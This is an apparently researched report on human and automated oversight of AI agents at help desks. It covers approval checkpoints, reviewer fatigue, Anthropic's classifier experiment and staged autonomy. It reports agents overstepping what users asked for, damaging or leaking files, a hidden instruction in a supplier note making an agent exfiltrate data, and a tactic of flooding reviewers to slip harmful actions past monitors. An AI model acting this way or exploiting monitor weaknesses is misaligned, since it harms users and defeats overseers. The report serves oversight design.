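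These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, including those that allocate work, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in Annex I products. The original date for the Annex III systems was 2 August 2026. According to the amending law, the delay occurred because technical standards were late and national authorities were set up late.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether a new language model or tool counts as a significant change. Ticket agents often get both, so the exemption may not last long. The version numbers in the audit trail would show when it ended.

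The EU's data-protection law already applies to tickets and logs, and the AI Act leaves it in place. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that member states may also keep or introduce rules that protect workers better than the Act does, so a company that lets an agent assign tickets to technicians should check national employment law now.

Neither the Singaporean framework nor the Australian guidance is binding, but the Australian guidance is stricter than the Act in one respect. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude assigning payroll roles even if the agent's actions were well logged.

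## When a human approval is a real check

In the sample log entry, technician 117 approved the agent's change at 09:14:15. The agent had read the ticket at 09:13:58, so the technician took at most 17 seconds. That is long enough to read a comment about 35 people who can't log in, but not to phone the warehouse and ask. The log would look the same if he had clicked Approve without reading anything.

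A checkpoint is a point where an agent's work stops, or where a person can stop it, for a human decision. The triage agent's permission table relies on checkpoints for free-text replies, closures and cases that affect many people. How many mistakes these checkpoints catch depends on the conditions in which the person decides.

### Five conditions

An approval is a real check if the reviewer would probably have refused a bad request. Five conditions have to hold:

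1. The reviewer sees the effect. "Assign PAY_ADM to user 20417" describes an operation. Its effect is that an employee can read and change everybody's salary.
2. The reviewer can judge the effect. He needs to know which role the work requires and whether her manager agreed. A network engineer may know neither.
3. The reviewer has time to read the request and look up what is missing.
4. The reviewer may refuse. If his bonus depends on closed tickets, or the person who wants the role is his boss, refusing costs him something and approving doesn't.
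5. The request reaches him before the effect becomes irreversible. Once the employee has opened the salary list, he can only limit further damage.

Meeting one condition well doesn't make up for failing another. A technician with all afternoon to consider "PAY_ADM" is still guessing if he doesn't know what the code means. Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet, because more evidence takes longer to read.

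Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises companies to show reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences, with the key factors highlighted. It also calls for a time limit on each request, a second reviewer in case the first is away, and a safe default, usually blocking the action, if nobody answers. Without that default, a request could go through because nobody objected in time.

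### Four kinds of checkpoint

A company can ask a reviewer to decide on a single action, a plan, a proposal the reviewer can edit, or work the agent has finished.

| Checkpoint | What the reviewer judges | What can get past a careful reviewer | Ticket work it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving one action | A single tool call, just before it runs | Harm that arises only in combination with earlier steps | A role change or a refund |
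| Approving a plan | The intended steps, before any of them runs | Anything the agent reads or changes its mind about later | A repair with several steps |
| Editing a proposal | The values that the agent filled in | A wrong value that looks normal, or a new mistake by the reviewer | Forms and replies to customers |
| Reviewing afterwards | The finished result | Harm that has already happened | Categories and internal notes |

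AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* compares two kinds of human approval for an agent that books leave. Without either, an employee who only asks whether she can take three days off may find that the agent has booked them. With "user confirmation", the agent shows her the request and she clicks Confirm or Reject. With "return of control", she gets a form filled in with the agent's values, and in the example she notices that her leave would start on a Sunday and corrects the date.

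Editing a proposal can invalidate the checks and approvals that came before it. Suppose an agent checks an employee's leave balance before showing her the request form. If she then changes three days to 100, the leave system has to check the balance again when she submits the form. At the help desk, a technician who changes the role in a proposal may grant one that the manager never agreed to.

The person who approves the leave request also made it, so her approval confirms which days she wants but is no evidence that she should have them. For the same reason, the employee in the payroll ticket should not be allowed to confirm her own role. For cases with a separate reviewer, AWS recommends a workflow that pauses while another application collects the decision.

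Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* recommends approval for actions that are hard to undo and review of the agent's output before anyone relies on it. An approval step in Jira keeps a ticket from moving to its next status until a named person approves or declines, and Jira records who decided and when. But the step controls only the ticket's status. According to the guide, administrators control an outside agent's own tools separately, so an agent with a payroll credential could assign the requested payroll role while the ticket still waits for approval.

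When nobody has time to review everything, Atlassian suggests a rule that selects a percentage of finished tickets for a person to audit. This takes little effort and delays no one, but the audit meets the fifth condition only for changes that people can still reverse.

### What Anthropic measured

Approval fatigue occurs when reviewers pay less attention after many requests for approval. Claude Code used to require approval by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, users accepted 93% of these requests. By August, the company put the figure at 97%. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

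A high approval rate alone, like a high rate of accepted suggestions, doesn't show whether people are reading what they approve. To measure attention, someone has to plant a request that reviewers should reject. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor.

The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The software never ran the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action.

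People refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people refused six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | People refused | People approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
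| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier caught 943 commands, six more than the classifier caught alone. A second reviewer helps most when the two make different mistakes. The classifier missed 116 commands. At their overall rate, the testers would have refused about 16 of these, but they refused six, perhaps because these commands also looked less dangerous to people.

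Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue explains this drop, but testers still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands at the start of a session, when they had little reason to be tired. Most of the failures must have another cause, such as prompts that are hard to understand or a belief that the software wouldn't suggest anything harmful.

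The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan arrives before the work starts, describes it in ordinary language, and covers choices that developers have opinions about. That makes it easier to judge than a command that follows dozens of others. The higher rejection rate doesn't show that people catch more danger in plans, however, because a developer may reject a safe plan that he finds clumsy.

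### The argument for automated review

On 14 August Anthropic began making automated review, which it calls auto mode, the default on several of its plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now describes auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

In the version Anthropic described in March, read-only actions and edits inside the current project run without review. The classifier judges all other actions before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision and text on a malicious web page can't reach it directly. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After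 three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, manual approval returns.

The case for replacing routine prompts with such a system runs as follows:

1. Most requests are harmless, so the right answer is nearly always yes.
2. People who keep giving the same answer stop reading the requests.
3. Their approvals therefore stop few dangerous actions.
4. An automated reviewer stops more of them, doesn't tire, and rarely blocks harmless work.
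5. People who receive fewer requests will judge the remaining ones better.

If all of this is true, a company should automate routine review and keep human decisions for the few actions that matter most.

Few people would dispute that most requests are harmless. The experiment supports the claim that attention declines, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized how late in a session each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers with long sessions may have differed from the others in some way besides tiredness.

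Approvals in real work may not catch as little as the 13.6% in the experiment, because the testers were not working on their own projects. A developer who has spent a month on a folder has more reason to notice a command that deletes it than someone paid to complete a set task. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and real developers have deadlines. Salerno and colleagues found that how closely practitioners monitor an agent also depends on how much they trust it.

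The claim about the automated reviewer has the most evidence, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, which sells the product and benefits when customers let Claude run for hours without interruption. Its experiment reports how many dangerous commands each side caught but not how many harmless ones each side refused, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The March article fills part of this gap. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. Anthropic has changed the classifier since then, so neither figure describes the current version exactly.

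Apollo Research, an outside company that evaluates AI safety, attacked the classifier with artificial cases. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tried 720 prompt injections against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded with all permission checks off, so the models' own resistance probably explains most of that result.

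Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Willison points out that a classifier with an 89% catch rate still misses 11% of the commands it should catch. That miss rate is far too high for an action that would ruin a company.

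Nobody seems to have tested whether people who get fewer requests judge them better. The experiment gives some reason for doubt, since even testers who had seen few prompts caught only about 17%. Reviewers may pay attention again if they get fewer prompts, but they will still fail if they can't tell what the command does.

#### From coding to tickets

Ticket operations are easier to describe than coding operations. Most people can understand "give this employee the Payroll Administrator role" better than a line of shell commands. In Yan's experiment, ordinary people read a plain-language description of every action and approved or denied it. They blocked about 60% of the overreach, refusing 27 of 34 attempts to post publicly that the user was travelling but only four of 34 unrequested calls to the airport. They seem to have judged actions more by what they would do than by whether anyone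 had asked for them. Bad requests were also common in the study, which probably kept people alert.

Consent is harder to establish at a help desk than in Claude Code. According to the March article, in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Claude Code's user is normally entitled to make decisions about the work, but a person who writes to a help desk may be asking for payroll access that she has no authority to approve. A classifier therefore cannot rely on her messages to establish consent.

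This is why AWS advises against relying on a language model alone to sort actions by risk if the model reads the same untrusted material as the request. It recommends using fixed rules to decide, with an optional model assessment that is rechecked against those rules.

Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which seems to conflict with its experiment. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a person reviews everything the classifier allows, the experiment's rates imply that the person would catch one more dangerous action for roughly every 175,000 actions reviewed. The advice makes sense only if reviewing a production change differs from clicking through prompts, because the reviewer has fewer decisions to make, has more time and knows the system. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

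### Oversight as a limited capacity

If attention runs out, every needless request uses up some of what a dangerous one will need. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts this idea into a simulation. It uses 125 possible actions of a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge, which Turan labelled as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Software gives each action a risk score and sends those above a chosen score to a simulated reviewer. The chance that this reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is

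*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *ℓ* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes up to the 25th review, catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th, and catches 20% from the 65th onwards.

Sending the reviewer too few actions lets dangerous ones run unseen, but sending too many wears the reviewer out. At a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. At a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action was sent.

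These results come from a simulation, not a study of human reviewers, and the harm from reviewing everything follows from the fatigue curve Turan chose. Simulated reviewers start out perfect, unlike Anthropic's testers, and never recover after a break. The exact percentages are therefore useless for planning a rota. The model shows that a policy which asks about more actions can be less safe, and what to measure in real reviewers to find the best share of actions to review.

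An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one harmful action behind many harmless ones. In the simulation, with 50 harmless actions in front, a policy that sent 88% of harmless actions for review let the harmful one through 40% of the time. A policy that sent 26% for review never let it through until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. Anyone who can open tickets can create such a queue, so a help desk should limit how many approvals one requester's tickets can generate.

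#### A day's worth of decisions

A help desk can estimate how many proposed actions its staff can review carefully. Suppose a technician has 360 minutes a day for reviews and a careful review takes three minutes. He can carefully review 120 actions a day. If the agents propose 1,200, he can review a tenth of them carefully or spend 18 seconds on each.

The better choice depends on how well the company picks the tenth. Suppose 12 of the 1,200 actions are harmful, hurried review catches 13.6% of them, as in Anthropic's experiment, and careful review catches 75%.

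| What he reviews | Harmful actions he sees | Harmful actions he catches |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,200, at 18 seconds each | 12 | 1.6 |
| A random 120, at three minutes each | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 120 that fixed rules select as risky, if these include nine of the 12 | 9 | 6.8 |

Careful review of a random tenth of actions catches fewer harmful ones than hurried review of everything. Let *s* be the share of all harmful actions that fall in the selection, *c* the catch rate of careful review and *h* that of hurried review. Careful review of a selection is better when *sc* > *h*, or *s* > *h*/*c*. Here the selection must contain more than 18% of all harmful actions. A random tenth usually won't, but a selection made by a simple rule, such as "every role change and every refund above €100", might well.

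Even in the last row, three harmful actions run without review and the technician misses two more. The company has to handle these five with narrow permissions, automated checks and a way to undo changes.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists further remedies for reviewer fatigue. Managers can rotate people between tasks, software can flag low-quality approvals, and companies can remove incentives to approve by default. The paper also suggests deliberate friction, meaning small obstacles that keep a reviewer engaged. Friction takes up reviewers' time, though, so it should apply only to the requests selected for human review. A compulsory 30-second wait adds up to ten hours over 1,200 requests, but one hour over 120.

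AWS accepts standing approvals for operations that really are routine. A reviewer approves a pattern once, and actions that match it then run without further approval. AWS wants each standing approval limited to a specific command, set of values or resource, and easy to revoke. For example, a technician could let the agent resend invoices to the address already on file. Letting it send any email to anyone would remove human oversight from a whole class of actions.

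### Prompts that hide the effect

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let this happen. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without asking. User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, in 31 the approval prompt didn't tell the user enough, and a few involved both.

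A typical uninformative prompt asks whether the agent may run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code that file contains, and the prompt shows none of it. Even a careful user can't tell whether the command is safe without opening the file. Zhong and colleagues conclude that large numbers of such prompts lead people to allow everything. Their conclusion is reasonable, but public reports mostly describe failures, so they can't show how often a prompt prevented one.

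One remedy is to let the agent work first and then show the user what changed. A file system built for this holds the agent's changes in a temporary layer. The agent sees its own edits, but the real files stay as they were until the user accepts the result, and the agent can't accept it on the user's behalf. Reading a secret can't be undone, so the system asks the user before the agent reads a sensitive file. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed it. In the other three, the damage stayed in the temporary layer, where the user could reject it.

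A ticketing system could do the same for categories, owners and notes, and show a technician the combined result of a run before it becomes final. It could also hold back a payroll role, as long as nobody can use the role until the reviewer accepts it.

#### Showing the consequence

An approval prompt can describe an action accurately even when an earlier step has made that action dangerous. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but a hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, but the file contains what the user said not to send.

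Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe. The first screen, a plain prompt, gave a short description. The second added the exact details of the call. The third, a log, also showed the user's original instruction and every earlier step in chronological order. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around one sentence about the combined effect, with links to the steps behind it.

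| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Whether arranging the facts helped further is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the arranged facts than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When harm depended on a chain of several steps, people did equally badly with both screens, with seven unsafe approvals out of 30 on each.

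With the better screens, people refused slightly more of the safe requests and took about twice as long as with the plain prompt. That is practical for 120 decisions a day but not for 1,200. The volunteers also saw many more unsafe requests than a help desk would, so they had good reason to stay suspicious.

The reliability of the screen's description of an action's consequences depends on the software that writes it. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which tracks where each file's contents came from, detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. A reviewer who trusts the screen may review less carefully when it shows nothing alarming. The researchers therefore want the screen to link each claim to its evidence and show where evidence is missing. They also suggest blocking clear violations automatically and sending people the cases that the monitor can't decide.

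### An approval screen for payroll access

Suppose the agent again chooses Payroll Administrator for the employee who only needs to enter her new team's hours. A plain prompt would read "Assign PAY_ADM to user 20417?" above two buttons. The redesigned screen below uses invented details.

| Part of the screen | What the reviewer reads | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "I've changed departments and can't enter my new team's hours in payroll." | The ticket, word for word |
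| Manager's consent | "Please give her payroll access for my team." Record 7731, 2 November | The approval record, which neither she nor the agent can edit |
| Exact change | Payroll Administrator for employee 20417, starting now, with no end date | The tool call that is waiting to run |
| Effect | She will be able to see and change the salaries of all 2,400 employees | The payroll system's definition of the role |
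| Reversal | An administrator can remove the role. Nobody can undo what she has seen | A list of operations and their inverses |
| Not checked | Whether a role with fewer rights would be enough | A fixed list of checks, compared with those completed |
| Choices | Refuse, choose another role, ask the manager, or approve | The approval program |
| Deadline | 15:00 today. Without a decision she gets no role, and the ticket goes to another payroll specialist | The approval program |

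This case needs a person because the manager's consent is vague. Software can confirm that record 7731 exists, but it can't reliably determine what "payroll access for my team" covers. A reviewer who reads that phrase just above "all 2,400 employees" can see that the two don't match. If managers had to choose a role from a list when they consent, ordinary software could compare that role with the agent's proposal and block a mismatch without a reviewer.

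The screen shows no recommended answer, and it keeps the agent's explanation behind a link so that the reviewer can form her own view first.

The request should go to a payroll specialist, who knows what each role allows, not to the technician whose ticket is about to miss its deadline. The specialist's manager should not count refusals against her. If she changes the role to Payroll Clerk, the software checks the new choice against the consent record and the company's rules. Her approval covers only that employee, role and period, and a separate program then assigns the role. If the agent changes any of those details afterwards, it has to ask again.

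The company can test the screen with the method from Anthropic's experiment. It tells reviewers to expect occasional tests, then adds proposals with the wrong role to the queue and makes sure they can't run. If reviewers refuse only two of 15 such proposals, they are doing no better than Anthropic's testers, and the company should stop counting their approval as a safeguard for payroll access.

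## Giving an agent more autonomy step by step

If reviewers catch the planted errors, their decisions over a few months show which actions the agent gets right. A company can use this record to decide which actions still need approval. It should judge each type of action separately, because an agent that labels tickets well may still be unsafe with payroll roles. Autonomy here means how much of one type of work the agent may do before a person has to approve it.

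### One type of action at a time

Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a long run of successful service restarts is no evidence that the same agent can safely replace passwords and keys. Restarting again often fixes a bad restart, but a bad key change can lock out the people who would have to repair it. Jarmak lets agents restart services freely but requires fresh confirmation for every destructive operation.

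*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a team whose agent installs routine patches alone, builds ordinary features with a review at the end, and needs an approved plan before it changes the login code. The team writes these levels down so they don't depend on individual habits, and revises them after a few months of results.

A promotion is any change that lets the agent do something consequential it could not do before. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts higher limits, wider access and fewer approvals as promotions. Under that rule, raising an agent's refund limit from €25 to €100 requires new evidence, even though the agent already makes refunds.

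The same paper warns that an agent's skill at analysis does not show that it can execute well. An agent that has only suggested teams, even if it was right 1,000 times, has never had to handle a tool call that times out. Once it can act, it may repeat the call and create a second ticket. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes the main damage shifting from wasted time and misleading advice to unsafe changes and late repairs when an agent starts to act, although this is a qualitative judgement, not a measurement.

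### Four steps

The sequence below starts with a run that has no effect, then passes through some of the five settings between advice and unsupervised action.

| Step | What happens | Evidence needed to start it | Who decides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | The software records the agent's choice but executes nothing, and staff decide without seeing it | A test on past tickets | The agent's owner | The agent reads data it should not |
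| Action on approval | A person approves or refuses every action | Close agreement with staff, and an explanation for each serious disagreement | The owner and the head of the team affected | A dangerous proposal, or reviewers who miss planted errors |
| Action with sampled review | The agent acts, and staff check a random share afterwards | Few corrections by attentive reviewers, and a tested way to undo the action | The same people, plus whoever would bear the loss | One serious error, or an error rate above the limit |
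| Action alone within limits | The agent acts, and software enforces caps and raises alarms | A clean sample, large enough by the formula for reviewing completed actions | The same people as for sampled review | An alarm, a serious complaint or a failed periodic check |

A shadow run is safe and takes little effort, but it can't show how requesters respond or what the agent does when a call fails. Agreement with staff also doesn't prove the agent is right, so when they disagree, somebody has to find out who was wrong.

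Nobody seems to know how long each step should last. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, recommends at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third. Even eight cycles provide little evidence if the agent assigned only two payroll roles in each. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* lists evidence to collect, such as overrides, incidents and stable results across shifts and teams, but lets each organisation set the thresholds.

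Jarmak cites a practitioner who suggests giving an agent more autonomy once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, and notes that no measurement supports the figure. Counting only unchanged proposals matters because technicians might correct the customer's name in every reply before approving it. The overall approval rate would then be 100%, but the agent would get every name wrong on its own.

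Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a rule for promoting an agent to more autonomy that sets no fixed duration. The share of outputs that people correct must be below a limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier, and a person must authorise the promotion. Taken literally, this rule would never promote an agent that had needed no corrections from the start, because its correction rate could not fall. Their pilot measured the quality of written advice and did not test the promotion rule. They acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking.

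*Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) deals with that risk by monitoring the reviewers. If they approve within seconds, never open the evidence and reject nothing for a quarter, the software suspends unattended action for that type of work.

#### Returning to an earlier step

Promotion should be slow and demotion fast, because a needless demotion wastes some staff time while a wrong promotion can do much more harm. In *HAIF*, any team member can demote the AI without formal approval. If every small error triggered a demotion, the agent would move back and forth between levels, so *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests a waiting period between changes.

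Jarmak holds that changing an agent's model, instructions or tools also reopens the question of how much autonomy its track record justifies. *Soei* (2026) proposes rerunning recorded tests and automatically reducing the agent's autonomy if a measure gets worse, for example because of a model upgrade.

After a small edit to the agent's instructions, a help desk could replay a few hundred saved tickets and review a larger sample of the agent's work for a week. Repeating the shadow run after every such edit would probably keep the agent from ever gaining more autonomy. A new model should go through a new shadow run. A new tool should start at the first step, and the company should also replay old tickets, because the model may now choose the new tool where it used to choose a safer one.

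#### Network repairs at Microsoft

In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026), of Microsoft Azure Networking, describes a production system whose agents diagnose and repair faults in a cloud network and gain autonomy step by step. To gain authority, the agents must meet thresholds for successful repairs, time taken, wrong actions, rollbacks and human overrides over a minimum period. If failures rise in one category of incident, the software reduces the agents' authority for that category. If failures rise everywhere, the whole system can go back to giving advice.

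Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood faults on their own, in minutes instead of hours. In less than 5% of cases they repaired something that needed no repair, and no customer noticed. The paper gives neither the number of incidents nor the thresholds for promotion, so outsiders can't judge how strict those thresholds were. The design also requires every action to be reversible, which is impossible for a help desk that sends email. At the highest level, agents may refine their own procedures. That seems unwise, because they earned the promotion with the procedures they had before.

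### A promotion decision for a routing agent

In this invented example, the triage agent has proposed a team for each of 10,000 tickets over four weeks, and technicians have approved or corrected every proposal. The company is now considering letting the agent route tickets itself and reviewing only a sample of its decisions.

| Ticket type | Tickets | Wrong team | Cost of one error | Cost of all errors without review |
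|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine faults | 9,000 | 90 (1%) | €5 | €450 |
| Access requests | 900 | 18 (2%) | €20 | €360 |
| Security reports | 100 | 20 (20%) | €2,000 | €40,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 128 (1.3%) | | €40,810 |

The agent was right 98.7% of the time, so a company that required 98% accuracy would give it more autonomy. But it sent one in five security reports to the wrong team, where an attack might go unnoticed for hours. Security reports make up 1% of the tickets and 98% of the expected cost. If the agent had misrouted all 100 of them, its overall accuracy would still have been 97.9%.

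If the company promotes the agent for everything except security reports, it can't rely on the agent's own categories to decide which tickets people review, because the agent's worst mistake is to take a security report for something else. The company instead writes a fixed rule that sends any ticket mentioning a suspicious message, a lost device or an unknown login to a technician. The rule flags 700 of the saved tickets, including 17 of the 20 misrouted security reports.

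At one minute per ticket and €30 an hour, reviewing only the flagged tickets and a random tenth of the others would save about €4,200 over four weeks. The three missed reports alone would cost about €6,000, so the agent stays on approval.

The company adds a separate model that looks only for signs of a security problem. Twenty misrouted reports are too few to test it, so the company replays 500 old security reports that played no part in building the rule or the model. The agent misroutes 100 of them, and the rule and the model together flag 98 of those. If they miss 2% in live work too, the missed reports will cost about €800 in four weeks.

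With the extra model, technicians review 1,200 flagged tickets and 880 of the rest. The company saves €3,960 in review time, loses at most €810 through ordinary errors, and gains about €2,350 overall. It would still gain €750 if the miss rate were 6%, which is roughly the highest rate that is plausible given the test results.

The head of the service desk and the head of security, whose team would bear the worst losses, can now reasonably approve the promotion for unflagged tickets, while flagged tickets still need approval. They also agree that the agent will need approval for all tickets again if it misses a security report or makes eight errors in a week's sample of 220. If its error rate stays at 1%, it would reach eight errors in about one week in 500, but if the rate rises to 5%, it would do so in most weeks.

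An agent can never gain autonomy over some actions this way. At 40 payroll role assignments a month, the company would need six and a half months to collect the roughly 260 flawless assignments its error threshold requires, and the supplier may well have replaced the model by then. Jarmak concludes that an agent may never collect enough evidence when serious failures are rare, and recommends permanently requiring approval for actions that are irreversible or could do widespread damage.

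### How experienced users supervise an agent

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use found that people who set the level of autonomy themselves tended to allow more of it as they gained experience. Claude Code still asked for approval by default at the time. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

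More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance, whereas experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

That explanation is plausible, but the numbers also fit other explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

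In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Users therefore made many of these interruptions for reasons other than catching a mistake, and the study doesn't measure whether the rest came in time.

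Other figures in the study suggest that supervision does decrease. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this fall as good news and the rise in interventions among customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, but if so, the number of interventions alone can't show whether supervision is good.

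Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. This is useful, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

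The study therefore shows that experienced users supervise differently, but not whether they supervise better. Giving up approval of each action may weaken oversight only a little, since the 1,053 testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Anthropic advises regulators to ask whether people can monitor and intervene effectively, rather than require approval of every action.

It is harder for a person to step in when an agent works at a help desk than when it writes code, which programmers can test before release. A technician can't interrupt a role change that takes one second, and there may be no one watching at night. Stepping in works only if the software delays the action or the technician can undo it.

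### Whether agents weaken their supervisors

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that supervising agents erodes the abilities people need to supervise them. When an agent does the routine work, people practise it less and lose track of what is happening, so they are less skilled when they have to take over the rare, difficult cases. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. If the agent's developers also treat approvals as a sign of success, training can favour work that a tired reviewer will accept.

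If the routing agent sorts 9,000 routine tickets in place of technicians, new technicians will no longer learn the company's systems by doing that work. They will need months of training instead.

The evidence for the whole chain is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies of automation, reports from programmers, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this measures the same supervisors before and after a year of working with an agent. Jarmak describes Bainbridge's evidence as industrial and older than today's AI, so applying it to code review is an analogy. The analogy is good because people generally get worse at tasks they stop doing, but it doesn't show how quickly this would happen at a help desk.

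Mitchell and colleagues suggest several remedies, and call for research to evaluate them.

**Practice without AI** means that supervisors regularly do the underlying task unaided. This directly addresses the loss of skill, but the paper reports no trial with people who supervise agents. If technicians route a random 50 tickets a day without seeing the agent's answer, at one minute each, the practice takes less than an hour of staff time in total. It also gives the company a fresh comparison between staff and agent, like a small permanent shadow run.

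**Rotation** moves people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of one task. Testers in Anthropic's experiment did worse as long sessions went on, which suggests that fresh reviewers do better. But none of the testers rotated, and even the freshest missed most of the dangerous commands.

**Separation of roles** means that the person who approves an action does not benefit from it. The argument from incentives is strong, but the paper's advice on role design is based on a framework that, according to Jarmak, has not been empirically validated.

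The best-tested idea may be to make reviewers think before they see the agent's answer. Jarmak summarises a 2021 experiment with 199 people in which such measures reduced reliance on wrong AI answers, while explanations did not. Participants liked the most effective versions least, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. A help desk that judges its approval screen by how much staff like it may therefore remove the most effective measures.

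Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while several steps are under way. Their reply shows that adapting to agents is harder, but people may still be able to do it.

#### Supervision by software

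Paul Fipps, who runs customer operations at ServiceNow, said that some clients "can't rely on humans" to keep agents in check (Burleigh, 2026, *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering ‘life-changing’ results with AI agents*). His colleague Amit Zavery told Fortune (2026) that agents are "very, very aggressive and very fast". ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, predicts that there will soon be 2.5 agents for every human (Kobie, 2026, *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount*).

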